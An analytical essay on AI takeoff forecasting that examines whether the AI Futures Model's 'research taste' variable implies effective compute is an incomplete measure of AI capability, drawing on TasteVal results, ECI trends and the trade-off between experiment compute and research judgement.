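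Finally, TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the ability to find one, which an actual laboratory needs. Every test of this ability has either shown AI at a lower level than in TasteVal or lacked a reliable standard for comparison. None has measured how fast this ability improves with general capability, which forecasters would need to know to check Jaffe and Sherburn's assumption. Other researchers can't rerun TasteVal while its tasks are secret, so any independent check will require a new test. Kanke proposes giving AI systems and human researchers the same research budget to divide among experiments they choose, and letting them change their plans after the first results.

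## Whether the taste variable concedes that effective compute is incomplete

The AI Futures Project builds its model on effective compute, which Epoch AI's *GATE* treats as a complete summary of AI capability. By adding research taste, the project seems to admit that effective compute leaves something out:

1. If effective compute captured everything about an AI that drives self-improvement, a takeoff model would need no other variable for the AI's capability.
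2. The AI Futures Model has such a variable, research taste.
3. Therefore, effective compute does not capture everything about an AI that drives self-improvement.

The conclusion may be true, but these premises don't establish it. Modellers often split a calculation into steps to make it easier to understand or adjust, so a model can include a variable that isn't strictly necessary. "Another variable" could also mean either another factor in producing research or another fact about the present that a forecaster has to know.

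### A separate factor or a separate state variable

A quantity can be a separate term in a model without being a state variable, which is a quantity whose present value the model must know to calculate what happens next. In a savings account, for example, next year's balance is this year's balance plus interest. The balance is a state variable, but the interest is not, because it can be calculated from the balance and the interest rate.

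*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calculates the AI's taste from its effective compute. Taste is therefore not a separate state variable, though the paper's description of it as a skill that the model "tracks" besides coding might suggest otherwise. Suppose someone stops a simulation in 2030 and asks a colleague to continue it. The colleague needs the parameters, the current software efficiency, and the laboratory's supplies of compute and human labour. The colleague can calculate effective compute from these figures, and then calculate the AI's taste from effective compute.

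A modeller could even remove taste from the equations without changing the forecast. Once AI does all the research, and ignoring the ceiling on taste, the growth law becomes:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T_AC × (C_train × S / E_AC)^m × experiment throughput

Here C_train is training compute, and the third factor is effective compute relative to the first Automated Coder's, raised to the power of the taste slope. T_AC, E_AC and m are constants. The 2026 version of the model, which simulates training runs, needs one more number, the effective compute of the AI in use, but taste still has no independent value.

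The argument therefore fails on either meaning of "variable". If the word means a factor in producing research, the first premise is false, because effective compute could capture everything relevant and still affect research in several ways. If it means a state variable, the second premise is false, because the AI Futures Model doesn't treat taste as one.

The argument is also too broad, because it would apply equally to coding, which the model treats as another separate factor that depends on effective compute. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the coding calculation has three adjustable settings: how much AI speeds up coding today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the capability level of the Automated Coder. Davidson's 2023 model likewise calculates the share of tasks AI can perform from effective compute. By the same reasoning, forecasters would have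 conceded that effective compute is incomplete before anyone added taste.

### What the model does concede

A forecaster can't work out how good an AI's taste is from effective compute alone, because the calculation also requires the Automated Coder's taste and the taste slope, and neither follows from the definition of effective compute. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every figure for effective compute and still disagree widely about taste. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives the Automated Coder a taste of 0.75 and uses a slope of 0.25, while an optimistic one uses a taste of 1 and a slope of 0.38. When effective compute has grown 100-fold, the cautious forecaster expects a taste of 2.4 and the optimistic one 5.8.

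The slope of the curve relating taste to effective compute varies between the modellers' simulations, but within any one simulation, two AIs with the same effective compute always have the same taste. The range of slopes reflects forecasters' uncertainty about the curve.

Models without a taste variable have a similar gap. METR's note on Kwa's simplified model lists the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of two key uncertainties in its forecast. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* argues more broadly that forecasters extrapolate easily measured quantities, such as effective compute, because they have had little direct evidence of how close AI is to doing AI research. Its example is the forecast *Situational Awareness*, which extends effective compute five years ahead to a threshold for automated research that Epoch AI calls subjective.

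The AI Futures Model thus concedes that effective compute must be converted into research ability, and that this conversion is uncertain. Effective compute could still be the only fact about the AI that a forecaster needs to know, depending on what it measures.

### What counts as performance

Every definition of effective compute compares the performance of AI systems. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older forecast, defines it as the physical compute needed to reach "a given level of performance" without algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project's definition refers to an equally "performant" model. Neither specifies which tasks count toward performance.

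If performance includes research performance, effective compute is sufficient by definition, because an AI that contributes more to research performs better and so has more effective compute. But then a forecaster can't use effective compute to predict how well an AI will do research, since someone would first have to measure its research performance to find its effective compute.

Effective compute may not be a single number under this broad definition. Suppose present-day methods would need 10 times today's compute to match a new AI's coding and 100 times to match its taste. Training with 10 times the compute would produce an AI with worse taste than the new one, and training with 100 times would produce one that codes better. To choose a figure between 10 and 100, a forecaster has to decide how much each skill matters to research, and that changes as experiment compute becomes scarce.

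The figure could also be infinite. Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that current AI is limited by its difficulty in learning continually and its need for large amounts of data. If a new method overcame these limitations and present-day methods couldn't at any scale, no amount of compute would let present-day methods produce an equally capable AI.

If performance instead means a score on coding or prediction tasks, researchers can measure effective compute without measuring research ability. They would then need to test whether effective compute determines taste, because two AIs with the same coding score might differ in their judgement about experiments.

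The AI Futures Project uses a coding test to determine where the taste curve starts, although it hopes that effective compute represents something more general than coding ability. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, co-author Brendan Halstead explained that the model uses coding time horizons only to forecast how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. He added that the team would like to interpret effective compute "as abstract 'capability' or ECI or something".

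A reader in the same discussion showed why this matters by proposing a causal diagram in which effective compute raises general capability, which in turn raises both the time horizon and AI's contribution to research. In this diagram, general capability "screens off" effective compute, so someone who knows an AI's general capability learns nothing more about its contribution to research from its effective compute.

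The reader illustrated his concern with four levels of effective compute. In his example, a forecaster expects the Automated Coder at level 4 because time horizons should reach a certain length there, then learns that they will reach that length at level 2. The Automated Coder should also arrive at level 2 if coding horizons and research ability rise together, but the forecast should stay at level 4 if they are unrelated. One of the modellers replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an Automated Coder.

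That answer is reasonable for coding, which the time horizon measures, but weaker for taste, which it doesn't measure. In the reader's diagram, taste would be another effect of general capability. A forecaster would need a second state variable only if something else also affected taste, such as the kind of training an AI had or how recent its experience was.

### Cases of equal capability and unequal taste

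#### A model trained for research judgement

Suppose a laboratory further trains two copies of a model with equal compute, one on coding and the other on choosing experiments and predicting their results. Both reach the same score for general capability, but the first has a taste of 1.2 and the second has a taste of 2. At the median slope, a difference of that size would normally take about 8 times as much effective compute.

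Chess is a real example of a skill that lags behind general capability. Another reader of the December 2025 post cited a leaderboard on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a chess rating of 1033, compared with 1500 for a modest club player. The reader was sure that laboratories could train their models to play chess well if they wanted to. Something similar may be true of taste, since Jaffe and Sherburn think laboratories may not yet be training for it directly. If they start, taste could improve quickly without a similar improvement in general capability.

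The AI Futures Model can't represent the difference between the two copies, because it assigns one level of taste to each level of effective compute. It also has no separate variable for data. Lifland notes that the model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, so a new collection of examples of good research judgement would have no special effect on taste.

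A defender of effective compute can answer that the model is meant to forecast a laboratory's progress over time, not to compare two versions of an AI. If the laboratory keeps the same split between training for coding and training for judgement, effective compute still determines taste. If it started to train for judgement, it would have more taste at any given level of effective compute, and a modeller could represent this by changing the parameters. Even if the laboratory trained more for judgement as chips became scarcer, the modeller could calculate the change from quantities already in the model.

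This answer fails if laboratories improve at training judgement at a different pace from training other skills. The model would then need separate measures of software efficiency for taste and coding, and the forecaster would have to know both. The defender also cannot count the judgement training as an increase in effective compute, because in the model such an increase would improve coding too.

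#### A model with outdated experience

Suppose two AIs were trained with the same compute and equally efficient methods, and finished training with equally good taste. One was trained a month ago and the other a year ago, in a field where half of a researcher's taste goes out of date every year. If neither has learned anything since, the older AI has little more than half the taste of the newer one, although their effective compute is the same.

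If taste is a stock of experience, as Sourbut argues, this case requires a second state variable, because calculating next year's stock requires knowing this year's, which depends on what the AI has learned so far. A commenter on the December 2025 post who shares Sourbut's view of taste objected that the model seems to treat it as a "generic competence". Another asked whether the model accounts for researchers developing taste faster when AI coders let them run more experiments. The equations don't include this effect, because they hold the distribution of human taste fixed.

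An AI's training compute and the efficiency of its training methods are fixed once it has been trained. So although the older AI now performs worse on current problems, the defender can't say that its effective compute has fallen.

A better answer is that laboratories will keep their AIs up to date. Kokotajlo suggests that regularly updating an AI's parameters and letting it learn from all its deployed copies might make up for its weaknesses as a learner. If an AI learned from every new experiment, its stock of taste would level off, and a forecaster could estimate that level without knowing the AI's history.

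This approximation works better the faster taste goes out of date. If 90% goes out of date each year, only a tenth of any initial difference in taste remains after a year of equal experience. If only 10% does, more than a third of the difference remains after ten years, so the forecaster has to know what the AI learned years earlier.

Even under the approximation, taste depends on more than effective compute, since an AI gains more experience in a laboratory with more experiment compute. The model already calculates experiment throughput, so a modeller could include this effect without adding a state variable. How much the AI learns from each experiment is harder to include. The commenter who shares Sourbut's account expects research on learning from less data to progress differently from research on effective compute, partly because gains in effective compute are easier to verify. If so,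 a forecaster would have to track progress in learning from less data separately.

#### A jump in taste per ECI point

Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier in TasteVal has risen much faster per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than it did before, which seems to be evidence for a second state variable.

Even if the curve gets steeper, however, an AI's ECI score is enough to predict its taste as long as all AIs with the same score have the same taste. The AI Futures Model would need a variable slope, but it wouldn't need to track each AI's taste separately. Evidence for a second state variable would have to come from AIs with the same score but clearly different taste.

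Jaffe and Sherburn's results leave limited room for such differences so far. Their two fitted lines account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier. Given how widely the multipliers vary, a model's multiplier typically differs from the fitted value by a factor of about 1.3. In the AI Futures Model, that would correspond to at most a 20% difference in taste, about as much as one doubling of effective compute adds at the median slope. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error.

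The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the position of the break to fit the data, and the fitted models come from leading laboratories that may have changed their training in similar ways at similar times. ECI scores also rise over time, so the results can't show whether the slope changed because AI reached a certain capability or because laboratories adopted new training methods around December 2025. Testing a recent, smaller model with an ECI score below GPT-5.2's 153.5 would help, because taste well above the old line would mean that capability alone doesn't explain the change.

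A defender can also point out that ECI is a score calculated from benchmarks, not a measure of effective compute. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* refers to a capability level "in effective compute or ECI", as if they were two units for the same quantity, but the conversion between them could have changed. If each ECI point now represents more doublings of effective compute than it used to, taste could rise faster per ECI point while rising at the same rate per doubling.

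For this to explain the whole break, each doubling of effective compute would have to add only about 1.3 ECI points, instead of the 4.5 that Cunningham and his co-authors estimated. Epoch AI has put the recent growth of the index at about 15 points a year, so effective compute would have to double more than 11 times a year, or grow more than 2,000-fold. That is far too fast, since even a 50-fold yearly gain in software efficiency, the top of the 80% interval in Epoch AI's newsletter essay, combined with Kwa's 2.6-fold growth in compute, gives only 130-fold growth.

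A change in the conversion could still explain part of the break, and so could the shape of the experts' learning curve, which makes the multiplier rise faster as models approach the expert level. Neither explanation requires a second state variable. But the close fit with ECI is no longer direct evidence that effective compute determines taste, because ECI is a different measure of capability.

### Pricing taste in compute

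Another way to defend effective compute is to express taste as an amount of compute. Jaffe and Sherburn already measure taste by the experiment compute it saves, and describe their score as "denominated in effective compute". If taste can be measured in compute, a separate unit may seem unnecessary.

However, their multiplier applies to the compute used for experiments, whereas effective compute in the AI Futures Model describes training compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 chips for experiments and 1,000 for training. If its compute multiplier doubles, its experiments produce what would otherwise have taken 2,000 chips, but its next training run still has 1,000. Better taste makes software efficiency rise faster, and effective compute increases only as the discoveries accumulate. The gain in taste therefore can't be added directly to effective compute, because it changes a rate of growth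 and effective compute is an accumulated total.

A forecaster could instead measure a level of taste by the effective compute an AI would normally need to reach it. Doubling taste takes 16 times as much effective compute at the median slope, but only 3 times as much at the slope of 0.64 that recent TasteVal results imply. This measure therefore depends on the taste slope, which effective compute does not provide. For an AI trained specially for judgement, the effective compute that matches its taste would also differ from the amount that matches its coding, so the forecaster would again have two numbers.

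Even the amount of experiment compute that equals a given improvement in taste depends, as Jaffe and Sherburn stress, on the tasks, the compute budget, the Coder that implements the experiments and the skill of the human experts. They found that the ratio between two of the reference researchers that anchor their scale could vary up to ninefold from task to task. If an AI had a multiplier of 3 on one task and a third on another, its geometric mean would be 1, but a laboratory working only on the first kind of task would get three times as much from its chips.

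The budget seems to matter less, at least over the range they tested. They recalculated the results as if every run had ended after anywhere from 5 to 35 hours instead of 40. With at least 10 hours, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the trend since December 2025 was slower with smaller budgets. The results don't show what would happen with the far larger budgets of leading laboratories.

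It also matters whether experiments run one after another (serial compute) or many at once (parallel compute). A multiplier of 2 on TasteVal means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. That isn't equivalent to reaching it in the same time with half as many chips, because researchers learn from each result before they design the next experiment.

Suppose a human expert needs 40 one-hour experiments on one chip, and an AI reaches the same score with 20. With a second chip, the expert can run all 40 experiments in 20 hours, but they have to design two at a time and can learn from the results only 20 times instead of 40. They will probably do worse than the AI, so doubling the chips doesn't fully make up for the difference in taste.

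A forecaster can't directly apply the compute multiplier measured in TasteVal to the AI Futures Model, because that model uses a laboratory's total experiment compute, much of which runs in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the one they measured. If so, their results understate how quickly taste is improving for a laboratory with many chips.

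The price also leaves out the compute an AI uses for its own thinking. Making Opus 5.0 think while its experiments ran had an estimated effect equal to 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend. A model's taste can therefore vary with how much the laboratory spends on running it, even when its effective compute stays the same.

Some differences in taste can't be expressed as an amount of compute. If an AI finds a solution that a human expert would never find, no amount of extra experiment compute would let the expert match it. TasteVal avoids this problem by comparing runs at the weaker one's final score, but a direct comparison with the expert then ignores how much better the AI's final score was.
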